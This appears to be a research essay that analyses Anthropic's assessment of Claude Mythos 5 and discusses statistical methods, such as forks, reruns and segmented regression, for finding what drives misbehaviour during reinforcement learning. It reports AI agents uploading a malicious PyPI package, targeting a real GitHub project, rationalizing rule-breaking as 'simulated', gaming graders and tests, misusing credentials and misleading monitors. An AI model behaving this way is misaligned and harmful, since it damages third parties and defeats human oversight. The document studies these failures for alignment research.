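Anthropic published a comparison of two models trained from the same checkpoint, taken from the middle of reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. One is the finished Mythos 5, and the other was trained from that checkpoint with more environments meant to teach good conduct.

The comparison appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The report covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

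### Measuring biased reasoning

Anthropic defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs only about 1% of the time. It could evidently recognize the evidence but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

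To compare models, Anthropic wrote 12 simulated scenarios and ran each five times, for 60 attempts per checkpoint. In some, the model has a narrow task, such as a hacking exercise, and has an incentive to publish a malicious package or attack computers outside the permitted network. Another language model scores the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. One bad sign is arguing that publishing a package to a registry isn't really "attacking" it. In another example, the model assumed that the real year was 2025 and took certificates dated 2026 as evidence that the internet it saw was fake.

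The scenarios, which Anthropic built after the incidents, brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models. This makes the evaluation sensitive, but it may also exaggerate the weaknesses of whichever models Anthropic used to develop it.

### A fixed evaluation and a changing training mix

Anthropic ran the evaluation early, midway and late in the reinforcement learning of two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It also used a language model to flag milder cases of biased reasoning in the training episodes of five models. An episode counted if the model being trained recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against the constraint.

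| Model | Episodes flagged early | Midway | Late | Mean evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% | Roughly 5 to 6 (final) |
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.4 (final) |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | About 4 (final) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.4 early, 1.9 midway, 1.7 late |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.9 early, 1.6 midway, 1.6 late |

The two measures differ most clearly for Opus 5. Its evaluation score improved from 4.4 to 1.7, almost entirely before the midpoint, but the share of flagged training episodes was 2.7% both early and late.

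One possible reason is that the evaluation gives every checkpoint the same 12 scenarios, whereas the flagged share depends on which tasks are in training at the time and is therefore subject to the composition effect. Anthropic warns that changes in its data mix make it hard to compare models directly. The same applies to the early and late parts of a single run if the mix changed in between, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it did. For example, if Anthropic added more impossible tasks to Opus 5's training, the model would have had more occasions to rationalize, which could have hidden an improvement. The figures for Mythos Preview may also leave out the three days of training that Anthropic discarded.

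The two measures may also capture different behaviors. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. In another 19% it invented an excuse to give up, and in 16% it guessed what the answer key contained. Only 0.5% involved the claim that the setting wasn't real, which was the model's main argument in the PyPI incident. Anthropic isn't sure how closely the milder forms are related to the severe one.

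Anthropic concludes that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models. Most of the older ones, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9 on the evaluation, while the newest two averaged below 2. But Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

A larger audit in the Mythos 5.1 system card supports part of this ranking. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model and found that Mythos 5.1 showed this behavior less than Mythos 5 and about as much as Opus 5. The judge was Mythos 5, which is a slight weakness because it was also one of the models being judged.

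### Does a flat rate mean that training doesn't reward the behavior?

None of the five models had a higher flagged share late in training than early on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its environments don't directly encourage biased reasoning, though elsewhere it says more cautiously that training is "not obviously" encouraging it consistently. Anthropic's inference is a reasonable first guess, since a behavior that earns extra reward usually becomes more common. But the average could have stayed flat or fallen even if some environments rewarded the behavior.

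Suppose 2% of Mythos 5's episodes came from environments with faulty graders that rewarded biased reasoning, and the rate in those environments rose from 5% to 40%. Suppose the rate everywhere else fell from 3.4% to 1.2%. The averages would then be

$$0.02 \times 5\% + 0.98 \times 3.4\% \approx 3.4\%$$

$$0.02 \times 40\% + 0.98 \times 1.2\% \approx 2.0\%$$

These match the early and late figures for Mythos 5, so the averages can't rule out a small group of environments that strongly rewards the behavior.

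Anthropic did examine one likely group, episodes in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It found that these made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and were concentrated in tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Some of these tasks were broken, so the intended solution wasn't available, and the model tried things like guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other people's accounts and making up data. In one case it used a coworker's credit card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox.

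Within the affected families of tasks, the rate of this excuse fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's run to 0.14% late. This is better evidence than the overall average, because if these tasks had rewarded the excuse, it should have become more common in them. Opus 5 did much better on the evaluation, yet its late rate was 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5's. The frequency of this excuse in training evidently does not predict well how a model behaves elsewhere.

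A smaller share of broken tasks could also explain the fall, even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments, but it doesn't say how many of these changes it made during Mythos 5's run.

The rate can also stay flat when some environments reward rationalizing and others penalize it equally strongly. Fixing the environments that reward it would still reduce the behavior. A model has more reason to rationalize when it is stuck, and a more capable model gets stuck less often. Its flagged rate can therefore fall even if it is just as willing to break rules on tasks it can't solve.

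The rate also depends on what the model writes. In a test on the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The classifier for biased reasoning checks for such arguments, so they may be less likely to mislead it, but it can't flag an argument that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic accidentally exposed written reasoning to graders, a mistake that Redwood Research criticized, and this could have trained its models to omit some of these arguments.

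A more direct test would compare the rewards of flagged and unflagged attempts at the same task. If flagged attempts earn more on average, the reward favors them, whatever happens to the overall rate. This seems possible for the most common form of biased reasoning. If the model is right that the tests won't check for a violation, breaking the rule doesn't lower its reward and may make the task easier. Anthropic doesn't report this comparison.

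### Subtracting one continuation from the other

The fork avoids many of these problems because both continuations started with the same weights and faced the same 12 scenarios.

| Checkpoint | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Continuation with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The added alignment environments are tasks designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries. In one example, Anthropic makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

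The drop from the shared checkpoint to the second continuation splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{2.8 - 5.2}_{-2.4} \;=\; \underbrace{(4.1 - 5.2)}_{-1.1} \;+\; \underbrace{(2.8 - 4.1)}_{-1.3}$$

The score fell by 1.1 points when training continued on Mythos 5's own schedule, and was another 1.3 points lower with the changed mix. Without the final Mythos 5 for comparison, we could easily have attributed the full 2.4-point drop to the alignment environments, almost twice their apparent effect. The median also fell by about 2 points on the original schedule and was about 2 points lower again with the changed mix.

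Some of the 1.1 points may come from a change in Mythos 5's own objective after the fork, as well as from the additional steps. The 1.3-point figure might have been larger or smaller if Anthropic had added the new environments to the run earlier.

Anthropic doesn't report how long either continuation trained or whether the lengths matched. If the second trained 50% longer than the first, and the score kept falling at the same pace as in Mythos 5, the extra training would account for about 0.55 of the 1.3 points. To account for all 1.3, the second would have needed about 2.2 times as much training as the first. A mismatch that large seems unlikely, and extra training might have had less effect than this calculation suggests, because Opus 5's score had mostly leveled off by the middle of its run.

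Anthropic also doesn't say what share of training the added environments took up or what they replaced. If they replaced flawed environments that encouraged biased reasoning, some of the improvement came from removing those. Anthropic doesn't say either whether the continuations differed in other ways, such as their rewards.

Chance is a smaller concern, at least for the evaluation itself. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (an assumption), the difference between two averages of 60 attempts has a standard error of about 0.46, so 1.3 points is nearly three standard errors. Anthropic calls the reduction significant. But five attempts at the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than five independent attempts. The comparison also appears to involve only one training run of each kind, and a second pair could differ by more or less.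 Anthropic used Mythos 5 to develop the scenarios, which brought out its biased reasoning, so they may make it look somewhat worse than its sibling.

The shared checkpoint scored 5.2, much worse than Opus 5 at its midpoint, but Anthropic doesn't give an earlier score for Mythos 5, so it is unclear whether biased reasoning on the evaluation rose or fell during the first half of the run. If Mythos 5 had started near Opus 5's early score of 4.4, biased reasoning would have increased while the flagged share of training episodes halved from 3.4% to 1.7%. That would be strong evidence against using the flagged share to judge what training encourages. If Mythos 5 had started at 7, both measures would have fallen. Evaluating one early checkpoint could distinguish these cases.

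A lower score also doesn't show how much less often the second continuation would take harmful actions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have slightly worse biased-reasoning scores than Mythos 5, at about 4.5 to 4.7. Yet in a simulated version of the hacking exercise, they took a severely harmful action in 22% and 39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real GitHub project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

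Those models differ from Mythos 5 in many parts of their training, so the gaps don't identify a cause, but they do suggest that something besides biased reasoning made Mythos 5 unusually willing to act. Running the hacking exercise on both continuations would show whether the alignment environments also affected that willingness.

### Two candidate versions of Mythos 5

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of the model, which gave it a chance to learn about alignment environments. One was trained on early versions of a few of these environments. The other was trained without them, but also with updated rewards that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions.

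| | Without the new penalty | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| With alignment environments | First version | No version reported |
| Without alignment environments | No version reported | Second version, released as Mythos 5 |

At the time, Anthropic was unsure how good the environments were. It had little evidence that they would help and weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version and, in the launch announcement, described the model's level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

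Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The comparison between the two versions can't establish this, because the new penalty could also have contributed. A model that has learned to ask fewer questions may decide for itself whether a computer is within the scope of an exercise, which would be a bad habit in the kind of test where the incidents happened.

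The improvement in usability is just as hard to attribute. Employees may have liked the second version because it interrupted them less, not because it was trained without alignment environments. Anthropic no longer believes that the environments did much to make the model lazy, which fits this explanation. Training the two missing combinations of environments and penalty would have separated their effects on both alignment and usability.

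The fork is better evidence that more alignment training would have helped. But Anthropic expanded its set of alignment environments after Mythos 5, and the fork used a broader set, so the 1.3-point difference does not estimate what the first version would have scored. Anthropic reports that the two versions behaved similarly, with only slightly different rates of misbehavior. Keeping the few early environments might therefore not have prevented much, unless the evaluations of the time missed an important difference. They may well have, since Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

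### Replacing 5% of the training data

OpenAI researchers had already tested a similar intervention with better controls. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that they had trained models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One model used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. For another, they replaced 5% of that data with invented conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. The conversations covered 12 areas, including health, law and engineering, and the reward depended on whether the model showed the relevant trait.

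The model with the 5% replacement scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not used in training, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Both models used the same amount of computation, so longer training can't explain the differences.

Further versions of the experiment changed the conversations or the reward:

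| What replaced 5% of the standard data | What the reward favored | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from all 12 areas | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations |
| Health conversations only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health |
| The same conversations as in the first row | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

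The task distribution and reward function often change together, but the last row kept the first row's task distribution and changed the reward function. The benefits disappeared, whereas seven of the same 10 evaluations improved significantly with the trait-based reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the reward produced the broad improvement and that the conversations alone were not enough. Anthropic could have run the same kind of control on its two versions of Mythos 5.

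The health-only result is surprising because the effects extended well beyond health. On impossible programming tasks, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although none of the added conversations involved programming. Anthropic similarly reports that training on a small set of chats about users' ethical dilemmas reduced misaligned behavior to zero on a test of AI agents. A small part of the mix can evidently change behavior on very different tasks, so an observer can't rule out a change in the mix as the cause just because the new tasks seem unrelated to the behavior.

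The conversations' effective share may also have been more than 5% if OpenAI's algorithm compares attempts at the same task, because detailed scoring criteria usually give some attempts higher scores than others.

The model also became more cautious, refusing 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the model with standard training. Refusals don't account for the whole improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only requests that both models answered.

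Another possibility is that the model learned to behave well when it recognized a test. It did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, which should look less like tests, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The figures imply an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. This difference doesn't prove that the model recognized tests, because the two groups also measure different behaviors, but the smaller gain may be a better guide to the benefit in ordinary use.

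The published error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs. The study also tests a different mix throughout training, whereas Anthropic's fork added alignment environments partway through.

One of OpenAI's comparisons lacks a matched baseline. The team trained two models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the damage spread. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model with trait training fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that extensive reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's good behavior harder to undo, in which case the trait conversations would explain less of the difference.

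## How to separate a changed objective from further training

The runs described so far differ in what their behavior can be compared with, and this largely determines what anyone can conclude from them:

| Run | What changed | Published? | Comparison available | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic hints | Accuracy of the hints, between runs | Yes | Six conditions, three matched seeds | Different tasks can change a behavior under the same reward |
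| LeetCode loophole | Nothing | Yes | Several runs, with and without the loophole | Hacking can jump under a constant objective |
| Flawed coding tests | Grader, at about step 180 | Yes | Fork, with one copy on the old grader | Effect of the new grader from that checkpoint |
| OpenAI Five | Game, network, reward settings | Mostly, with dates | One rerun in the final game | Less computation could reach higher skill |
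| NVIDIA's eight runs | Tasks, limits, resets | Yes, without exact steps | Run 1 extended without a reset | The first reset probably prevented a decline |
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage | Tasks and rewards, at step 1,300 | Yes | Scores before and after the stage | Combined effect of the whole stage |
| o3 | Unknown | No | Four checkpoints, same tests | Reward-seeking rose, but not why |
| Mythos Preview | Environments, after a rollback | Partly | Discarded branch and its replacement | The old environments could produce the habit |
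| Mythos 5 | More alignment environments in one branch | Partly | Fork from the middle of the run | The new mix probably reduced biased reasoning |

To interpret a difference between two checkpoints, we need to know how the model would have behaved after the same amount of training under the old objective. The six methods below, ordered from weakest to strongest, can help estimate this. All of them need a held-out evaluation scored the same way at every checkpoint.

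### Marking every change on the curve

The easiest method is to plot the behavior against training steps and draw a line at each change to the tasks, graders, limits or reference policy. A change can't have caused a rise that began before it, so the plot can rule some causes out.

The timing of a bend in the skill curve is weak evidence of its cause. OpenAI Five's developers changed something about every two weeks, so if the changes were evenly spaced, any bend would fall within a week of one. Coincidences are common even with fewer changes. If a run of 10,000 steps has 20 evenly spaced changes, an unrelated bend has a 20% chance of starting within 100 steps after one of them.

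*rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a schedule short enough to mark in full on a plot. The run lasted 510 steps in three stages, with length limits of 8K, 12K and 12K tokens. At the start of the last stage, the team switched to difficult problems, reset the optimizer and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy, so a single line on the plot at that step would represent three changes.

The method relies on a complete record of changes and a policy that responds to them quickly. A policy may need hundreds of steps to discover an exploit in a new environment, and the developers may have changed something else by then. The effective training mix can also drift without any entry in the record.

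### Fitting a jump and a change of slope

Researchers who study the effects of laws or school closures often have no untreated group to compare with. They measure the outcome repeatedly before and after the event and fit a segmented regression. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* gives the model as

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T)\,D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

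$Y_t$ is the behavior at training step $t$, and $T$ is the step at which the objective changed. $D_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The slope before the change is $\beta_1$, the immediate jump is $\beta_2$, and the change in slope is $\beta_3$. The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the lines don't explain. As *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* explains, the method compares behavior after the change with the old trend line, extended past the change.

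In a hypothetical run, the hacking rate rises steadily from 6% at step 200 to 10% at step 1,000, when the developers change the mix. At step 2,000 it is 18%. If the earlier trend of one percentage point per 200 steps had continued, the rate would have reached 15%, so the change appears to have added three points.

But a straight line is only one way to extend the trend. If the log-odds of hacking had been rising at a constant rate instead, the old trend would have reached 18.2% by step 2,000, and the change would have added nothing. Before the change, the two curves differ by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. With 1,000 test attempts per checkpoint, each measurement has a standard error of almost a full point, so the data couldn't show which curve was right.

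Having few checkpoints makes this worse. The model has four coefficients and needs at least two measurements on each side of the change. The o3 study of coding style had only four checkpoints. If a change had fallen in the middle, the fitted lines would have passed exactly through all four points, leaving no errors to judge the fit by. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) cites rules of thumb that call for six, eight or twelve measurements on each side.

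More test attempts at each checkpoint can't fully make up for having too few checkpoints. van Leeuwen and colleagues analyzed the mathematics scores of Dutch schoolchildren before and after two pandemic lockdowns, with at least 30,000 pupils at each time point. For one cohort, the basic model estimated that the yearly gain fell by 7.3 points after the first lockdown. Adding a separate jump for the second lockdown reduced the estimated fall to 1.5 points. When they instead allowed the underlying trend to be curved, the estimate became a rise of 24.8 points. They suggest this happened because they had only three time points after the first lockdown. In their simulations, the chance of detecting a jump depended mostly on the sample size, while the chance of detecting a change in slope depended on the number of time points.

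Neighboring checkpoints also tend to share random deviations, because each one inherits its weights from the one before. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5, an average over twelve checkpoints is about as precise as an average over four or five independent ones. Statistical models can correct for this, but they need many measurements, and ordinary regression did better in simulations with fewer than twelve measurements.

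The regression also attributes every departure from the old trend to the dated change. If the developers changed the mix and raised the length limit at the same step, the estimate includes the effects of both.

### Counting exposure instead of steps

Step counts hide how much the policy trained on each environment. A better horizontal axis would be the number of informative attempts from environment $e$ up to step $t$:

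$$E_e(t) = \sum_{s \le t} n_s\, w_{e,s}\, m_{e,s}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of attempts at step $s$, $w_{e,s}$ is environment $e$'s share of them, and $m_{e,s}$ is the fraction of its groups that contain both successes and failures. If each informative attempt from environment $e$ has a constant effect $k_e$ on the log-odds of hacking, the total change is approximately $\sum_e k_e E_e$.

Suppose a run has two environments, A and B. In the first 1,000 steps, the policy makes 400,000 informative attempts in A and 100,000 in B, and the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.3. In the next 1,000 steps, it makes 250,000 in each, and the log-odds rise by 0.6. Constant effects of 0.02 per 100,000 attempts in A and 0.22 per 100,000 in B explain both rises exactly. On this account, an attempt in B has eleven times the effect of one in A, and the pressure toward hacking appears to double when plotted against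 steps only because B's share of attempts grew.

This calculation is possible only because the mix changed. If A and B had kept the same shares, their exposures would have risen together, and developers could not have separated their effects. Developers need at least as many different mixes as effects to estimate, so with many environments they would have to group them into a few families. Two unknown effects can also be fitted exactly to almost any two stretches, so a fair test would use the estimates to predict a third.

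The main weakness is the assumption that effects add up. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* found that domains competed when trained one after another, and that earlier or later stages could cancel a stage's gains. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four domains, separately and together. Joint training did clearly worse than separate training on mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse on code. The effect of an attempt therefore depends on what else the policy is learning.

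KL distance doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how far the policy has moved without identifying the environments that moved it.

### Forking at the change

Forking the run provides an actual model for comparison, rather than an extended trend line. The second branch starts with the same weights and optimizer state and continues under the old objective.

In the invented run, hacking was 10% at the change and 18% later on the new mix. If a branch on the old mix reaches 15% over the same number of steps, the rise splits as follows:

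$$\underbrace{18 - 10}_{8} \;=\; \underbrace{(15 - 10)}_{5} \;+\; \underbrace{(18 - 15)}_{3}$$

Five points come from continued training and three from the change. The straight-line estimate was right in this case, but confirming it required the second branch. If that branch had also reached 18%, the change would have made no difference.

A three-point difference between the branches may be due to chance. With 1,000 test attempts per branch, the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. More test attempts would reduce this error, but not the variation between training runs. Even under the same objective, two branches sample different attempts during training and can end up behaving differently.

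This table shows how often two sets of branches would differ by at least three points, in either direction, if the change had no effect. It assumes that results vary normally between runs and ignores the error from testing:

| Standard deviation between runs | One branch of each kind | Four branches of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 point | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
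| 2 points | 29% | 3% |
| 4 points | 60% | 29% |

If the standard deviation were 4 points, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more between single branches more often than not, so such a gap would be almost no evidence of a real effect. Even if it were 2 points, developers would need about seven branches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point effect.

Measuring the variation between runs is simple but expensive. Developers can train several branches from the same checkpoint under the same objective and see how much they differ. They should measure the behavior in question, since runs with nearly identical mathematics scores may differ greatly in hacking. In the LeetCode experiment with an imperfect monitor, for example, hacking became dominant in one of three runs with the same settings.

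Developers also have to decide whether to match the branches by training steps or by computation, because equal numbers of steps may mean unequal numbers of tokens if the new mix contains longer tasks. They can match steps to test whether the later checkpoint would have behaved differently, or match computation to test whether the same compute budget would have produced a different result.

A fork also measures the effect of a change from only one checkpoint. The same environments might have had a much larger effect if they had been introduced at step 100, when the policy's behavior was less settled.

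### Applying the same changes in another order

Training on the same environments in a different order can separate their effects from the effect of timing. Here is an invented example, with the rise in hacking in percentage points:

| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +1 (A) | +6 (B) |
| B, then A | +5 (B) | +2 (A) |

Hacking rises by an average of 5.5 points during training on B and 1.5 during training on A. It rises by an average of 3 points in the first half and 4 in the second. The environment therefore matters much more than the timing. Someone who had seen only the order with A first might have concluded that hacking accelerates over training.

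These averages are misleading if training on one environment changes the effect of the next, and such effects can be large. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of several domains. They compared different orders with training on all the domains together:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
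| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

All three models trained on the same sets of problems, but their logic scores differ by more than 30 points. A calculation based only on the number of attempts per environment would not have accounted for most of this difference.

Forgetting plausibly explains why science scores were higher when science came last. With two domains, a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25% on science, compared with 41% for the reverse order. But forgetting doesn't explain the logic scores, because the model did worse on logic when it had trained on logic most recently. Earlier training on science seems to have made logic harder to learn. In two-domain tests, training on science before or after logic lowered the logic score, while mixing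 the two raised it.

Yang and colleagues measured ability, so their results do not show whether misbehavior depends as strongly on the order of environments. They do show that an environment's effect in one schedule may not carry over to another. Developers would need to repeat each order with several seeds to distinguish such order effects from chance.

### Rerunning with a constant objective

The strongest test of whether further training changes a behavior is to train from the beginning under one objective, with several random seeds. If misbehavior rises in nearly every run, the rise did not require a change in the schedule. OpenAI's Rerun was close to this test, but four of its settings still changed and OpenAI ran it only once.

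Developers could give matching runs the same tasks, as Soubki and colleagues did in the hint experiment, so that neither condition has an advantage from easier tasks.

Researchers would have to choose which objective to hold constant in a comparison run, and the choice could change the result. A run that uses the original run's early task mix throughout shows what more training on that mix does. A run that uses the final mix from the start may fail at first because the tasks are too hard for an untrained policy. It may be worth running both, since a behavior that increases in both is less likely to depend on a particular mix.

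Even with a constant configuration, the effective mix of environments will drift unless developers enforce a quota of informative groups from each one. To meet that quota, they may have to keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones, which changes the task distribution, so no rerun can hold everything constant while the policy improves.

Several complete reruns would cost too much for the largest models. Smaller models can partly substitute, but they may lack the skills the behavior requires. Short forks from several points in the original run may be the best affordable alternative.

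### Changes that respond to the behavior

Developers often change the objective in response to recent results, as NVIDIA and Anthropic did, and this biases a segmented regression. If they act when measured misbehavior is unusually high, the last point before the change will tend to sit above the true trend and tilt the fitted line upward. Extending that line then overstates how much misbehavior would have occurred without the change, so the change looks more effective than it was.

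A fork avoids much of this bias because both branches start from the same checkpoint. If the true hacking rate at the change was 8% and the measured 10% was too high by chance, continued training added seven points instead of five, but the difference between the branches is still three points.

Without a fork, developers can test the checkpoint again on fresh prompts before they intervene, and use only the second measurement as the baseline. They can also choose at random which behaviors to address first. If ten need attention, they could add data for five and leave the other five until the next stage. The delayed five would show how much improvement to expect without the added data, though data for one behavior may affect the others. Delay would be unwise for dangerous behaviors, but most weaknesses developers find during training are less serious.

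### Several changes at once

A simple fork also can't separate changes made at the same time. The last stage of *rStar2-Agent* began with three changes, and testing every combination of them would take eight branches. Five branches would give a rougher answer: one with all the changes, one with none, and three that each leave out one change. Comparing each of those three with the complete version would show what the missing change adds when the other two are present, but not what it does alone.

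### When early training determines what happens later

The cause of a behavior can also come well before the behavior becomes visible. The alignment research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which a policy chooses among three actions. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. As in the formula from *Beam Model Technical Report*, a common action gets a stronger push than a rare one with the same advantage. If one of the good actions starts at 10% and the other at 5%, the first gets twice the push, which makes it still more common. It eventually dominates, even though both earn the same reward.

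When the two actions start equally likely, random sampling determines which becomes more likely. Runs with the same starting point and reward can therefore end up favoring different actions. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduce this variation.

In another version, a hack always earns full reward, while honest work succeeds on only 80% of tasks. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to do honest work reliably. But the hack still earns more reward on average, so with enough further training the policy switches to hacking. An observer would see good behavior turn bad even though the objective never changed. Geodesic cautions that the model doesn't prove that language models behave this way.

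If they do, a late fork could mislead. Suppose a flawed environment made a habit common during the first 500 steps, and the developers then removed it. A fork at step 5,000 might show the habit growing equally fast on every available mix. That would correctly show that the current mix wasn't responsible, but the old objective could still have caused the habit. To check, developers would have to fork the run before step 500 and leave the flawed environment out of one branch.

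### If every run follows a similar schedule

One might object that forecasting doesn't require separating a changed objective from further training. If developers always lengthen tasks, add agent environments and repair graders in roughly the same order, a behavior that became more common during the last run will probably become more common during the next one, whatever the cause.

This is a good argument as long as the practices that shaped the earlier runs continue. OpenAI found that reasoning about graders and oversight increased in o3's training and in more recent runs, so the o3 trend was a useful guide for that behavior. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether the increase came from more training or from a recurring change in the environments.

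The forecast becomes unreliable when practices change, as they often do. For example, the share of training episodes that Anthropic flagged for mild biased reasoning fell during the runs of both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but stayed flat for the next models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The distribution of environments differed between these models.

Even a reliable forecast wouldn't show that greater capability causes the misbehavior, because capability, the number of steps and exposure to flawed graders usually rise together within a run. A behavior caused by any one of them will correlate with the other two. For example, if every run adds easily hacked computer-use tasks in its second half, hacking will rise along with capability each time. Repairing those tasks could stop the rise in hacking even as capability continues to grow.

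If a few environments are responsible for the problem, developers can repair them, but if capability itself is responsible, they can expect the problem to return however carefully they choose their environments. A trend that predicts the next model equally well in both cases can't help them decide what to do.

### A result that would count against capability as the cause

If misbehavior grows with capability, it should rise when a model improves under a constant, well-checked objective. A rerun with such an objective would contradict this if the score on held-out programming tasks rose from 40% to 55%, as in the original run, while hacking stayed at 10% in several seeds. That result would show that capability growth of this size is not enough to increase hacking, provided the uncertainty was small enough to exclude the rise seen in the original run.

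A fork could provide similar evidence. If both branches became equally capable but hacking rose only on the new mix, the mix would be a better explanation than further training.

A finding that misbehavior stayed flat as capability grew would be convincing only if the evaluation gave the model realistic opportunities to misbehave and could detect it when it did. The runs would also have to be long enough, since hacking in the LeetCode experiment stayed rare for dozens of steps before it became dominant. One such finding would refute the claim that misbehavior always grows with capability, but not the claim that it usually does.

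Some existing results count against the broadest version of the claim. OpenAI found no significant net change in misaligned actions on a test of power-seeking during o3's capabilities training, although the rate was already high at the start. Biased reasoning on Anthropic's evaluation fell during the training of Opus 5. But the objectives may have changed during these runs too, so a falling trend in misbehavior is no better evidence of capability's effect than a rising one.

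Greater capability could also lead a model to misbehave more often without making it more willing to do so, because a stronger model may find more exploits. Developers could check this by explaining the same exploit to an early and a late checkpoint. If both then used it equally often, the late checkpoint's higher rate of misbehavior was probably due to greater skill at finding exploits.

### What developers would have to publish

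For outsiders to apply even the weaker tests, a developer would have to publish at least the following:

- For every evaluated checkpoint, its step number, the attempts and computation used so far, and the checkpoint it continued from, including any rollbacks.
- The step and content of every change to the tasks, graders, penalties, length limits, sampling settings, reference policy or optimizer.
- The reason for each change, and whether the developers decided on it before or after seeing the model's behavior.
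- Each environment family's planned share, its actual share of attempts, and the fraction of its groups with mixed outcomes, over time.
- Detected hacking rates for each family, with the dates on which known flaws entered and left the run.
- Results for every checkpoint on the same held-out tests, with the number of attempts and any change in scoring.
- The results of any forks or repeated runs, including the variation between seeds.

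A developer could publish most of this without revealing the tasks. For example, it could call an environment family "office work 3" and report the family's share of the training mix and its hacking rate. Outsiders would have to trust that the families were sensibly defined, but they could see whether a rise in misbehavior coincided with a change in the mix.

Some information may be too sensitive to publish even in this form, but independent evaluators could examine it privately, as in Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's models. OpenAI is to let Apollo query intermediate checkpoints and give it relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement-learning runs and their rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information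 for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable.

If Apollo had the dates of the changes and enough checkpoints, it could mark the changes on the behavior curve, fit a regression and perhaps estimate exposure. Forks, reordered schedules and reruns require new training, which Apollo can't do if it can only query checkpoints. OpenAI would have to run that training itself or give Apollo the means to do it.
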